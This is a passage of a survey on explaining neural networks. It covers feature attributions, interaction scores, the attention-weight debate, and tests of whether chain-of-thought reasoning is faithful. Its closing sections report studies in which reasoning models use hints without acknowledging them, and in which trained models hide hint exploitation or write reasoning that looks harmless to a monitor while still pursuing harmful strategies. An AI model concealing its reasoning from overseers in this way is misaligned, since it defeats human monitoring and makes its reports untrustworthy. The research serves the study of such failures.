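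Each rule treats its two inputs alike, and each output rises from 0 to 1. Any method that gives interchangeable inputs equal scores, and whose scores add up to the total change in output, must therefore give each input ½. The heatmaps for the two rules would be identical, with the hand and the plates equally bright, but a sentence could distinguish the rules with the words "both are needed" or "either is enough".

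The plain gradient does distinguish the rules, but the difference isn't very informative. Under OR, removing either input alone changes nothing, so both get zero, as they would in a model that ignored its input. Under AND, both inputs get 1, as they would under f = x + y, where each contributes independently.

Changing the baseline helps more in telling AND from OR. Sarpong and Commey show that for AND with the baseline (1, 0), integrated gradients give (0, 1), because only y is missing and adding it raises the output from 0 to 1. The same calculation for OR gives (0, 0), because the output is already 1. Scores from two baselines can therefore show a difference between functions that scores from one baseline miss, as long as the reader knows what each baseline means.

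Highlights can sometimes separate the rules as well. In *Rationales for Sequential Predictions*, Vafa, Deng and colleagues (2021) look for the smallest set of earlier words from which a language model would still predict the same next word. They start with no words, repeatedly add the one that most raises the probability of that next word, and stop when the model predicts it. For the word "constitutionality" in a sentence about a court case, GPT-2 needed only "Supreme", "Court", "challenge" and "the". Such a highlight would contain both inputs under AND but only one under OR. However, a reader who sees one input highlighted cannot tell whether the other would also have been enough or was irrelevant.

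### Interaction scores

Defenders of attributions have a more direct reply, which is to score pairs of inputs as well as single ones. The interaction between x and y is the effect of having both, minus the effects of having each alone:

f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0)

The score is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 for AND and 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for OR. A positive score means the inputs have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects, and a negative score means their effects partly duplicate each other.

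*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) extends this to any number of inputs by averaging each pair's interaction over random orders, much as Shapley values average each single input's contribution. Its scores for single inputs measure what each input does on its own. For AND, the scores are 0 for x, 0 for y and +1 for the pair, and for OR they are 1, 1 and −1, so both sets still add up to 1.

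They tried this on a model that classifies film reviews as positive or not. In a review saying that fans of the whodunit "won't be disappointed", the interaction for the negation made up 0.778 of the total change in output. A single score for each word could not have shown that one word reversed the effect of another. On a model that answers questions about a passage, the interactions showed which words the model had matched, such as "percentage" in the question and "percent" in the passage. This partly answers the objection that attributions cannot express relations, at least when both of the related items are in the input.

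One of the other interactions is harder to interpret. In a review beginning "A crisp psychological drama", the words "A" and "crisp" had an interaction of 0.48, although "A" had almost no effect on its own. Dhamdhere and colleagues suggest that "crisp" counts for more at the beginning of a review, and that "A" marks the beginning. That may be right, but the score does not include this reason, so the researchers had to supply it in words.

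Scoring interactions also produces many more numbers. A sentence of 20 words has 20 single words to score, 190 pairs and more than a million possible groups. Dhamdhere and colleagues kept the calculation manageable by first using integrated gradients to pick out a few influential words.

Li and Zhang (2023), in *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, try to shorten the list by allowing two kinds of interaction. An AND interaction takes effect only if every word in a group is present, like "take", "it" and "easy" in "take it easy". An OR interaction takes effect if at least one word in the group is present, like "boring" and "disappointing" in a review that calls a film both. The OR rule then needs one term instead of three. Their method splits the model's output between the two kinds to minimize the sum of absolute scores, while still reproducing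 the output for every combination of masked words.

The lists may also be shorter in practice than they could be in theory. According to *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning* (2024), only a few interactions in a trained network have effects above a chosen threshold, and their number grows roughly in proportion to the number of inputs. A shorter list is easier to read but doesn't necessarily take less computation to produce, because Li and Zhang's basic procedure still uses the model's output for all 2ⁿ ways of masking n words.

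### Where the model looked and what it found there

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should use models simple enough to understand directly. She objects that saliency maps don't show how the model used the regions they highlight. Her example is a picture of a dog with two maps, one marking the evidence for a Siberian husky and the other marking the evidence for a transverse flute. The two maps look essentially the same. She points out that researchers usually publish only the map for the correct class, so readers don't see that the map for an absurd class would have looked just as convincing.

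Part of this problem can be fixed. Selvaraju and colleagues also found that maps from older methods based on pixel gradients were nearly identical for different classes. But for a picture of a cat and a dog, Grad-CAM highlighted only the animal they asked about. They then showed people maps for pictures containing two kinds of object and asked which kind each map was for. Combining one of the older methods with Grad-CAM raised the share of correct answers from 44% to a still unimpressive 61%.

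Even when the maps for two answers differ, they show which region mattered but not what the model used in it. Selvaraju and colleagues asked a model about the color of a fire hydrant that was red with a yellow cap. The map for "red" highlighted the lower part and the map for "yellow" highlighted the cap, as one would hope. But the second map would look the same if the model had recognized the cap by its shape and answered "yellow" because such caps are often yellow. Similarly, in the experiment with doctors and nurses, the maps highlighted faces and hair. The researchers themselves inferred that the model had learned a gender stereotype, and they checked the training pictures to support this.

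Concept-based attributions try to fill this gap by naming what the model found as well as where. A current example is ConEx, from Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*. For a picture of a hornbill, it can report that the concept "yellow beak" contributed to the classification and highlight the beak. It works in several steps:

1. GPT-4o lists visual attributes for each class, such as "long sharp beak" for a green heron.
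2. A segmentation model looks for these attributes in the images. ConEx drops those that appear in too few images of the class or cover too little of the object.
3. For each remaining concept, ConEx takes the classifier's average activations for 100 image segments that show it and subtracts the average for 100 segments that show other concepts. The result is a direction that stands for the concept inside the classifier.
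4. In a new image, ConEx finds where the activations match this direction, and combines this with an ordinary attribution map for the class.
5. It blanks out the matching region and measures the relative drop in the probability of the class. If the probability fell from 0.8 to 0.6, for instance, the concept would get a weight of 0.25.

Elisha and colleagues tested whether people could understand the concepts. They showed 58 participants images with one concept highlighted and asked them to choose the matching concept from five candidates. Participants chose correctly 72% of the time with ConEx, compared with 58% and 34% for two earlier concept-based methods.

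However, GPT-4o proposes the names from general knowledge about the class, not from the classifier, so ConEx is unlikely to report a concept that nobody would associate with that class. For example, "hairstyle" might never appear on a list of attributes for doctors. ConEx therefore loses some of the ability to reveal unexpected evidence, which was the main attraction of attributions. A name may also be only approximately right, since a direction labeled "yellow beak" could respond mostly to yellow. ConEx can show where concepts appear in an image only for convolutional networks. For vision transformers, which mix information between all parts of an image, it can only score concepts for a whole class.

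### Which limits belong to the form

Many common complaints about attributions apply only to particular methods. The plain gradient gives zero scores in flat regions, a problem that integrated gradients avoid. Signed scores can show evidence against an answer, which attention weights cannot do. *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning* objects that saliency maps give only local and linear information. "Linear" fairly describes the plain gradient, but not Shapley values, which compare the model's outputs on very different inputs. "Local" applies to all of these methods when they explain a single decision, since a score for one picture may not hold for the next. A sentence can at least state a general rule, such as that any picture with both a pointing hand and plates will get the same answer.

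Any method that gives each input one score, uses a single baseline, and meets the requirements of equal treatment and completeness will score AND and OR identically. Researchers can avoid this only by changing one of these conditions, for example by adding scores for pairs of inputs.

The most basic limit of attributions is that someone has to decide in advance what will get a score. Scores for pixels can point to places in an image, scores for concepts can name what is in those places, and scores for pairs of words can show some relations. Each extension makes attributions more expressive and closer to language, but the list of things to score is still fixed before the method runs, whereas a free-text rationale can mention things that nobody listed in advance.

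A model might represent even the waitress's uncertainty about the orders in its activations, and a researcher who found that representation could measure its effect on the answer. But the measurement would only give the representation a score, and someone would still have to say in words what the representation stood for.

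## Do attention weights and gradients show what the model used?

A score for a word or an image region is only useful if it reflects how much the model relied on that word or region. Researchers examined this most closely for attention weights. These weights are part of the model's computation, but researchers disagreed through 2019 and 2020 about whether a large weight on a word means that the word was responsible for the output.

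### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should roughly agree with other measures of importance, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction. They tested this on text classification, question answering, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Most of their results are for BiLSTMs, older networks that read a text word by word in both directions and then apply a single layer of attention.

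For the first test, they ranked the words of each text by attention weight and by gradient. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. The average τ ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 depending on the dataset and class. The attention ranking agreed about as poorly with a third ranking, based on deleting one word at a time. The gradient and deletion rankings generally agreed better with each other.

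In a simpler network that processed each word separately before applying attention, τ averaged 0.48 to 0.84. This suggests that the problem arises because a BiLSTM mixes information from other words into each word's representation before applying attention.

Jain and Wallace applied the second test to a film review that contains the phrase "what a waste of time". The model gave the review a score of 0.01, meaning that it was almost certainly negative, and put a large attention weight on "waste". They then searched for weights that were as different as possible from the original ones but changed the output by no more than 0.01. They found a set that emphasized "was" instead, and the score was still 0.01, so heatmaps of the two sets would highlight different words for the same prediction. Even shuffling the original weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

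They found such alternatives for many texts. The main exception was recognizing diabetes from hospital records. When the model had detected diabetes, changing the attention weights usually changed the prediction, probably because a few words in the record clearly indicate the diagnosis.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested the weaker claim that attention weights correctly rank the importance of the representations the attention layer receives, rather than of the original words. They first set the largest weight to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and reran the rest of the model. This usually affected the output more than removing a random weight did, which counts in favor of attention. But in the vast majority of cases, the model's decision stayed the same.

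Serrano and Smith removed attention weights from the largest down until the model's decision changed. A good ranking should need few removals. They also ranked the same weights by gradient, which measures how strongly the decision would respond to a small change in each weight. For 10 of the 16 models that mixed information between words, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking in more than half of the texts. They concluded that attention predicts importance, but only noisily.

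### "An" explanation or "the" explanation

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted that attention and gradients often disagree, but rejected the argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had changed the weights by hand, separately for each text, and left the rest of the model unchanged. In a real model, the component that computes the weights is trained together with the rest, so perhaps no trained model would produce the alternatives. Such a search also has a lot of freedom, since the average review in one dataset has 179 words and the output is a single number.

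They also argued that attention can provide one of several possible explanations for an output. Even if a model could have reached the same output by weighting other words, the weights it did use may still be meaningful.

Wiegreffe and Pinter ran their own experiments on six binary classification tasks. They first forced the model to give every word the same attention weight. On two news datasets this made almost no difference, with F1 falling from 0.964 to 0.960 on one and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the other. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of positive cases a model finds with the share of its positive calls that are right.) They dropped these datasets because a model that doesn't need attention can't be used to test whether attention explains anything.

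Next they trained eight copies of each model, differing only in their random starting values. On short film-review sentences the copies had similar attention weights. For patients without diabetes the weights varied a lot between copies, so it is less impressive that Jain and Wallace could find different weights there.

They then trained entire models to act as adversaries. An adversary had to imitate the original model's predictions while making its attention weights as different as possible. Training minimized

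(difference in predictions) − λ × (difference in attention),

where a larger λ puts more emphasis on changing the attention. The adversaries partly succeeded. They matched the original F1 scores on all four remaining datasets with clearly different weights, but the differences were less extreme than those that Jain and Wallace had found by hand.

Finally, Wiegreffe and Pinter checked whether the weights were useful to another model. They built a simple network that processes each word without its context, and they fixed each word's weight in advance.

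| F1 score | Diabetes | Anemia | Review sentences | Full reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, learned attention | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| Original model, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simple network, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple network, weights it learned itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple network, original model's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
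| Simple network, adversary's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network did better with the original model's weights than with weights it learned itself. The adversary's weights usually gave much worse results, except on anemia, where a few words tend to determine the answer and the adversary's weights had stayed closer to the original model's.

So attention weights contain information about which words matter for the task. But the original model may not have relied on a useful word as much as its weight suggests. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves say their adversaries should give pause to anyone who wants one true account of how the model connects input and output. Adversaries may be harder to train for other tasks, however. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the same method did not produce different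 attention weights for question answering or for deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

Whether "an explanation" is good enough depends on its purpose. A reader who wants one reasonable account of why a review is negative may be satisfied with a weight on "waste", but the weights are less useful to a developer who wants to know which words caused an error, because the output is the same whether the weight is on "waste" or "was".

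Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, focused on the purpose of the explanation. They observed that people usually show attention weights to tell a model's developer which input words mattered most. Gradient and deletion methods are designed for this purpose and account for the whole path from the input words to the output, whereas an attention weight describes one point along that path. Convenience is also little reason to prefer attention, since computing a gradient takes one line of code. They found it ironic that researchers were judging attention by comparing it with gradients instead of just using the gradients.

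Bastings and Filippova acknowledge that the dispute relied heavily on text classification, where attention may not matter much. Random attention weights barely affect a classifier, but equal weights make a translation model substantially worse. Even in translation, earlier work had found that gradient-based attributions matched words with their translations better than attention did. Bastings and Filippova do not regard the alternatives to attention as fully reliable, and they doubt that scores for input words alone could fully explain a deep network.

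### Attention in generative models

The models in this dispute had only one or two layers of attention and chose from a short list of labels, whereas today's language models have many more layers and generate text. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (Dangal and Shakya, 2026) tested whether shifting attention in small generative models changes their behavior in the expected way.

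They started from the idea that articles, prepositions and punctuation help a model carry information across a sentence. If this depends on how much attention these tokens receive, increasing that attention should help the model use earlier text. So in every layer, they added a constant to each of these tokens' attention scores before softmax turns the scores into weights. To check that the change worked, they measured attention to these tokens from five positions away. With the largest constant, it rose by 16% in one model and 24% in another.

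The models mostly did not improve as expected. GPT-2 and the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 showed no significant gain at any distance. The 3-billion-parameter version got worse, although this result comes from only two runs. OPT-1.3B improved by an average of 1.6 percentage points at short distances and got slightly worse at long ones, for a net effect of about zero. Dangal and Shakya conclude that these tokens contribute through the information in their representations rather than the amount of attention they receive.

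This is a better test than a correlation because it changes the attention and measures the effect. But the shift was confirmed only at a distance of five positions, and many of the null results are for distances of 40 or more. The experiment also changed every layer in the same way, so it provides little evidence about whether particular attention weights matter. All the models had fewer than 3.5 billion parameters.

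They also argue, less convincingly, that the rate at which attention falls with distance does not predict memory. Their evidence is a memory test with invented names. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT ranked the correct name above three others in 84.0% of trials, compared with 58.5% for the smaller Llama model. But attention fell more slowly in OPT, so this comparison fits the view they reject.

### The randomization test

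Developers who switch from attention to gradients need some assurance that gradient methods depend on what the model has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a simple check in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, starting with the layer closest to the output and working back until no learned weights were left. At each stage they recomputed the saliency maps. A map that explains what the network learned should change a great deal as the learned weights are replaced.

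Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation, a variant that keeps only positive signals on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps hardly changed when the upper layers were random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which contains no trained model. Combining guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM also failed, although the combination had helped people in the study by Selvaraju and colleagues recognize which object a map was for.

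With integrated gradients, the signs of the scores changed almost immediately, so the positive evidence in the new maps no longer matched that in the original. But the maps still looked similar, with the outline of a bird visible even after several layers had become random. This is probably because the method multiplies the average gradient by the difference between the image and the baseline, so the object's shape shows through regardless of what the network does. Someone judging the maps by eye could easily have thought that they still explained something.

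In a second test, the researchers trained a network on images with randomly shuffled labels. The network could memorize these labels but could not learn any real connection between objects and classes. A method fails the test if its maps for this network look the same as those for a network trained on the correct labels.

A map that fails either test cannot be trusted to reveal what the test changed. If the map would be the same without the learned weights, it cannot help a developer find a mistake that the network learned, though it may still show where the edges in an image are. Passing means much less, since a method that calculated meaningless scores from the weights would also pass.

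### An impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general limit on complete methods, whose scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. These methods include integrated gradients and Shapley values.

An example with one input shows how completeness can cause trouble. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the actual input is 2, and consider two models:

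- The first outputs x/2, so its output rises steadily from 0 to 1.
- The second outputs 2x up to x = 1 and 3 − x after that, so its output climbs to 2 and then falls back to 1.

Both outputs are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the actual input, so every complete method must give the input a score of 1 in both models. Yet a small increase in x would raise the first output and lower the second. If x were a down payment and the output a loan approval score, an applicant would get the same explanation whether they should slightly increase the down payment or slightly reduce it.

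The theorem extends this to many inputs under three assumptions:

1. The method is complete.
2. The method is linear. In particular, if a model simply adds up a separate function of each input, the score for an input depends only on that input's own function.
3. The set of possible models is rich enough that a model's behavior near the actual input can vary freely while its behavior elsewhere makes up the difference. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

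Suppose someone must use only the scores to decide between two hypotheses about the model's behavior near the input, such as whether the output rises or falls when a feature increases. By the theorem, no rule for reading the scores can guarantee better results than random guessing. In the worst case, a rule will report a behavior at least as often when it is absent as when it is present. The same limit applies to checking whether the model uses a feature it should ignore.

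The theorem concerns guarantees, so it does not show that integrated gradients are misleading for any particular network. Someone who knows that a model is simple, for example that its output always rises with each input, can rule out the troublesome cases. The theorem also does not cover methods that lack completeness, such as the plain gradient. The plain gradient is ½ for the first model above and −1 for the second, which correctly shows whether the output rises or falls when the input increases slightly.

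The most direct solution is to change the input and run the model again. Increasing x from 2 to 2.1 gives 1.05 in the first model and 0.9 in the second, which answers the question without any attribution. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on suitable inputs. Complicated behavior can require many runs, but more runs make the answer more accurate, whereas computing a complete attribution more precisely would not.

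### Measures of faithfulness that disagree

Accepted measures of faithfulness can rank the same explanations in opposite orders, so researchers cannot simply pick the most faithful method from a ranking. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) constructs an example with four input features and a model that gives its answer a score of 20. Three explanations each select their two highest-ranked features.

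| Features selected | Score with only these | Score without these | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 7 | 5 | 20 − 7 = 13 | 20 − 5 = 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 6 | 1 | 20 − 6 = 14 | 20 − 1 = 19 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 6 | 20 − 1 = 19 | 20 − 6 = 14 |

Sufficiency ranks features 2 and 3 above features 3 and 4 because keeping only 2 and 3 preserves slightly more of the model's score. Comprehensiveness ranks features 3 and 4 higher because removing them leaves little of the score. Neither measure contains a mistake, and the model is not especially unusual, since adding a feature never lowers its score.

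The explanation that selects features 1 and 2 does worst on both measures, but it does best on a third, infidelity, which measures how well an explanation's scores predict the change in output when one feature at a time is removed. This explanation gives the four features scores of 12, 3, 2 and 1. These equal the drops in output from removing each feature alone, so its infidelity is a perfect 0. The other two explanations have infidelities of 25.5 and 28.

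Shanklin and colleagues made up this model to prove a point, so it shows that such conflicts are possible but not how common they are. They argue that the measures disagree because each tests a different claim. An explanation that selects two features could mean that the answer depends on them, or that they are enough to support it. Explanations usually don't specify which is meant, so someone has to decide based on what the explanation is for.

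Lending is one case study. United States law requires lenders to give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision, partly to discourage discrimination and partly to help applicants see where they fell short. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing the factors with the largest Shapley values relative to an approved reference applicant. Shanklin and colleagues show that this amounts to adopting one particular measure of faithfulness, and that its mathematical properties alone do not justify using it for these notices. Calling an attribution "faithful" therefore means little without specifying the measure and why it suits the purpose.

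### Tests with a known answer

Researchers can get around the choice of measure by creating cases where they already know what the model used. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues did this in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) by giving models passages that contradict what they had learned in training. For example, a model might remember that the football club Newport County has its headquarters in Newport, but receive a passage that places them in Ankara. If it answers "Ankara", it must have used the passage, and if it answers "Newport", it relied on memory. A good attribution should make these cases easy to tell apart.

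They tested five models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on four datasets and compared four methods. Two were integrated gradients and deleting one word at a time. The third used the weights from one influential attention head (a component that computes one set of attention weights) in the last layer. The fourth, which they call MechLight, searches all layers for the head that most favors the model's answer over the competing answer and uses that head's weights as the scores.

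When one passage contradicted the model's memory, the five highest scores from deletion removed about 20% of the uncertainty about which source the model had used, and the five highest from MechLight removed 16.5%. Those from integrated gradients and last-layer attention each removed only about 9%. Sun and colleagues found this surprising because both methods do well on standard tests of faithfulness. When two passages contradicted each other and the model's memory, MechLight removed 24.9% of the uncertainty about which passage the model had used, and deletion removed 17.9%.

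Integrated gradients were better at the narrower task of finding an answer word that the model had copied from a passage. They often ranked it among the top few words, almost as high as MechLight did. So a method can find the right word and still be poor at showing whether the model used the passage. Every method also favored one position in long texts. Integrated gradients and deletion tended to favor the later passage, and the two attention-based methods favored the earlier one.

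These results only partly support attributions, since even the best method left most of the uncertainty unresolved. They also bear on the dispute over attention, because MechLight, the best method overall, takes its scores from attention weights. However, it first uses other evidence to choose which attention head to read. It also needs the competing answer in advance, which is possible in these tests but often not in ordinary use.

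### Training a model to have accurate attributions

Another response is to change the model instead of the explanation. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue that attributions fail because nobody trained the model to support them. For instance, a gradient is a good estimate of the effect of removing a word only if the model is roughly linear between the input with the word and the input without it, and ordinary training doesn't encourage this. Deleting the word can also mislead, because the resulting input may be unlike anything in the training data.

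They define a faithful attribution by two conditions. First, it must predict the effect of an intervention, such as hiding a word, without running the changed model. If Δ is the actual change in the output and Δ̂ is the change that the attribution predicts, then

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ

for some small tolerance ξ. Second, training must have prepared the model for the intervention, so that its response is not just a reaction to a strange input.

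Their company, Guide Labs, built an 8-billion-parameter language model called Steerling-8B to meet these conditions. The model is trained to fill in words hidden behind a mask, so it learns to process the mask as a missing word. The attribution for a word is the change in output when the mask replaces it. This makes the choice of baseline much less arbitrary.

The model also has a layer of named concepts just before the output, drawn from a library of more than 33,000. For each word it might produce, the score is a sum of contributions from the concepts plus a remainder that belongs to none of them:

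score = φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ + ρ

The contributions are exact because the model computes its output by adding them up. Adding this layer does not seem to reduce performance much. Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

The design makes some attributions accurate by construction, but only for specific interventions. The score for a single word is the measured effect of hiding that word. Under an OR rule, where either of two words is enough for the answer, both words score zero, and the scores do not show that hiding both would change the answer. The concept scores show exactly how the active concepts produced the output, but not how the many earlier layers turned the input into those concepts. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that they guarantee only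 particular attributions, and they do not claim that people can understand the whole model.

A concept's label can also be wrong even when its score is accurate. In an example from Madsen and colleagues, a concept labeled "sports" might also contain information about gender. Its score would correctly predict the effect of suppressing the concept, but someone who read only the label would not know that gender played a part.

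## Do free-text rationales report what the model used?

Feature attributions use quantities inside the model, though they can misidentify what mattered. Sarkar (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that a model's own explanations lack this connection. When someone asks a language model to explain an answer, it produces more text the same way it produced the answer, without inspecting the computation behind that answer. Sarkar calls the result an "exoplanation" because it comes from outside the process it seems to explain.

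In one example, New York lawyers submitted a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. A lawyer had tried to check one of the cases by asking ChatGPT whether it was real. ChatGPT answered that it was, and that it was available in databases such as Westlaw and LexisNexis. This answer was no better evidence than the original citation, because the same process produced both.

Sarkar is right that a model has no record of its training data or weights to consult. But when a transformer writes an explanation, attention lets it draw on activations from earlier positions, including those it used to produce the answer. It therefore has some information about how it reached the answer, though nothing in ordinary training ensures that the explanation reflects this information accurately. Sarkar's argument is a good reason not to assume that a rationale is accurate, but it does not prove that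 a rationale can never be accurate.

The argument also applies less well to a chain of thought, which comes before the answer and so can influence it. Researchers can test whether it does by editing the chain of thought and seeing if the answer changes.

### Changing the reasoning text

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran several tests of this kind on a model with 175 billion parameters, using eight multiple-choice tasks. They first cut the chain of thought short after each sentence and asked the model for an answer. Compared with having no chain of thought, having the full one changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions.

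Next, the researchers inserted mistakes into the model's reasoning. In one problem, 30% of a people called the Huhulians own a TV, and 24% of those own at least four, so the correct answer is 7.2%. The researchers used another model to change the 24% in the reasoning to 20%. The original model continued from the altered text, calculated 6%, and chose 4.67% because 6% was not an option. The question still contained the correct figure, so the model was evidently following the written reasoning.

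Two further tests checked whether the reasoning text might help for reasons a reader could not see. Replacing it with rows of dots gave no improvement over having no reasoning, so the benefit does not come just from the extra computation that a longer text allows. Rewording it left accuracy about the same, so the choice of words probably did not encode useful hidden information.

The influence of the reasoning also depended on model size. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the largest model did. On addition problems, the reasoning had less influence in larger models and on easier sums. The text is less necessary when a model can already answer the question, which also fits Cox and colleagues' results on logical deduction.

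A model that does not need its written reasoning may still follow it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes the two. Cutting the text short tests whether the model needs it, while inserting an error tests whether the text constrains what comes next. Barez and colleagues note that an edited chain of thought may be unlike anything the model would write, so a changed answer could be a reaction to the strange input. Deleting words to compute an attribution has the same problem.

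Newer models can follow their reasoning text very closely. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three reasoning models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. (Developers train reasoning models to write a long chain of thought before answering.) Each of the 50 lists had one item that almost always appeared, such as Albert Einstein. The researchers then planted a sentence at the start of the chain of thought, telling the model to avoid Einstein because he was human and it hated humans. Across all 50 lists, the share of answers with the expected item fell from over 99% to 26% for DeepSeek-R1 and to about 8% for two Qwen3 models.

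These experiments answer part of Sarkar's objection by showing that reasoning text can help produce the answer, but they do not show that the text includes everything else that influenced it. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent way to find out how the model actually reasoned.

### Looking for omissions

A rationale can misreport the model's reasons by leaving out something that affected the answer or by naming something that did not. Editing the rationale can help detect the second error. If a rationale presents a step as the basis for the answer, but the answer stays the same when that step is removed, the claim is at least doubtful. This test cannot detect an omission, because the missing factor is not in the text.

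To find omissions, researchers add something to the input that changes the answer and check whether the explanation mentions it. In one experiment in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues reordered the options in a prompt so that the correct choice always had the same letter. According to Barez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that letter on new questions, but their explanations never mentioned the pattern. When the letter was wrong, the models gave detailed arguments for it. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%.

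Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, automated the search for influences on a model's answer. They trained small language models to give a label and an explanation, and trained another model to find words whose insertion would change the label. In one example, the first sentence describes a man in a black suit, and the second says "A tall person in a suit." The model correctly answered that the second might or might not be true. Inserting "blue" before "suit" changed the answer to "contradiction". The new explanation was "A man is not a tall person", which is false and does not mention the color.

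If W is the set of inserted words and E is the set of words in the new explanation, the test counts the explanation as unfaithful when the label has changed and

W ∩ E = ∅,

meaning that the explanation contains none of the inserted words. The researchers also checked 800 cases by hand and found no explanations that had paraphrased the inserted words.

By combining this search with random insertions, they found at least one unfaithful explanation for 31% to 37% of the sentence pairs in e-SNLI and 49% to 59% of the questions in CoS-E. Because the researchers tried several words at several positions in each text, and one failure was enough to count, these figures don't estimate how often ordinary explanations are unfaithful. They also acknowledge that an inserted word might only have shifted the model's focus to another part of the text, which would then be the more direct reason for the new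 answer.

Sun used a version of this test in 2026, inserting random adjectives before nouns. An insertion that leaves the label unchanged provides no evidence either way.

### Hints given to reasoning models

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic applied this approach to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

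*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models, including several released in late 2025 and early 2026. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint, and then again with each of six hints pointing to a wrong answer. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to the hinted answer, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning in those cases acknowledged relying on the hint. Overall, the reasoning did so in 69.7% of cases, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size was a weak predictor of this rate.

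| Hint, if the wrong answer is C | Switches to C | Reasoning acknowledged the hint (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose C in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5 |
| A Stanford professor believes the answer is C | 2,034 | 53.9 |
| Data tags in the prompt list C as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9 |
| The automatic grader expects C | 2,829 | 77.7 |
| Someone got C from the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4 |

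Young left the sixth hint, moving the wrong answer to the first position, out of this comparison. It caused only 186 switches, which suggests that few happen by chance. But even 150 chance switches would be a substantial part of the 650 in the first row, and would make that row's acknowledgment rate look too low.

Young describes the pattern as a difference between social pressure, which the reasoning often omits, and rule-breaking, which it usually mentions. The wording of the hints could also explain some of the difference. The answer-key hint explicitly told the model to use the information, which makes that hint harder to follow without mentioning it.

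No single percentage can describe how faithful a model's reasoning is, because results for the same model vary widely with the setup. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 39% of the time in the Anthropic experiment and 74.8% in Young's. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment, and possible updates to the model. In another study that Young describes, which used logic puzzles, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. The judging method also matters. Qwen3.5-27B's rate was 68.3% with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge and 98.9% with a combination of keyword matching and three other judges.

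Someone who reads only a model's final answer will usually not learn about the hint, even when the chain of thought mentions it. Using keywords, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) sorts 10,506 such cases and finds that 55.4% mention the hint in the reasoning but not in the answer, while only 11.8% mention it in neither. Keyword matches include hints that the model mentioned without relying on them, and the brevity of final answers may partly explain why they omit the hint.

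Outside researchers cannot make this comparison for many commercial models. Hao and colleagues excluded closed models from their experiments because the raw reasoning is not public.

Training can widen the gap between what a model does and what its text mentions. According to Young, the Anthropic researchers also trained models in settings that rewarded exploiting a hint. The models learned to use the hints more but mentioned them less than 2% of the time. Barez and colleagues describe a related experiment in which developers rewarded reasoning that looked harmless to a monitor. The models learned to write such reasoning while still carrying out harmful strategies.

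### The same hint in a rationale and in an attribution

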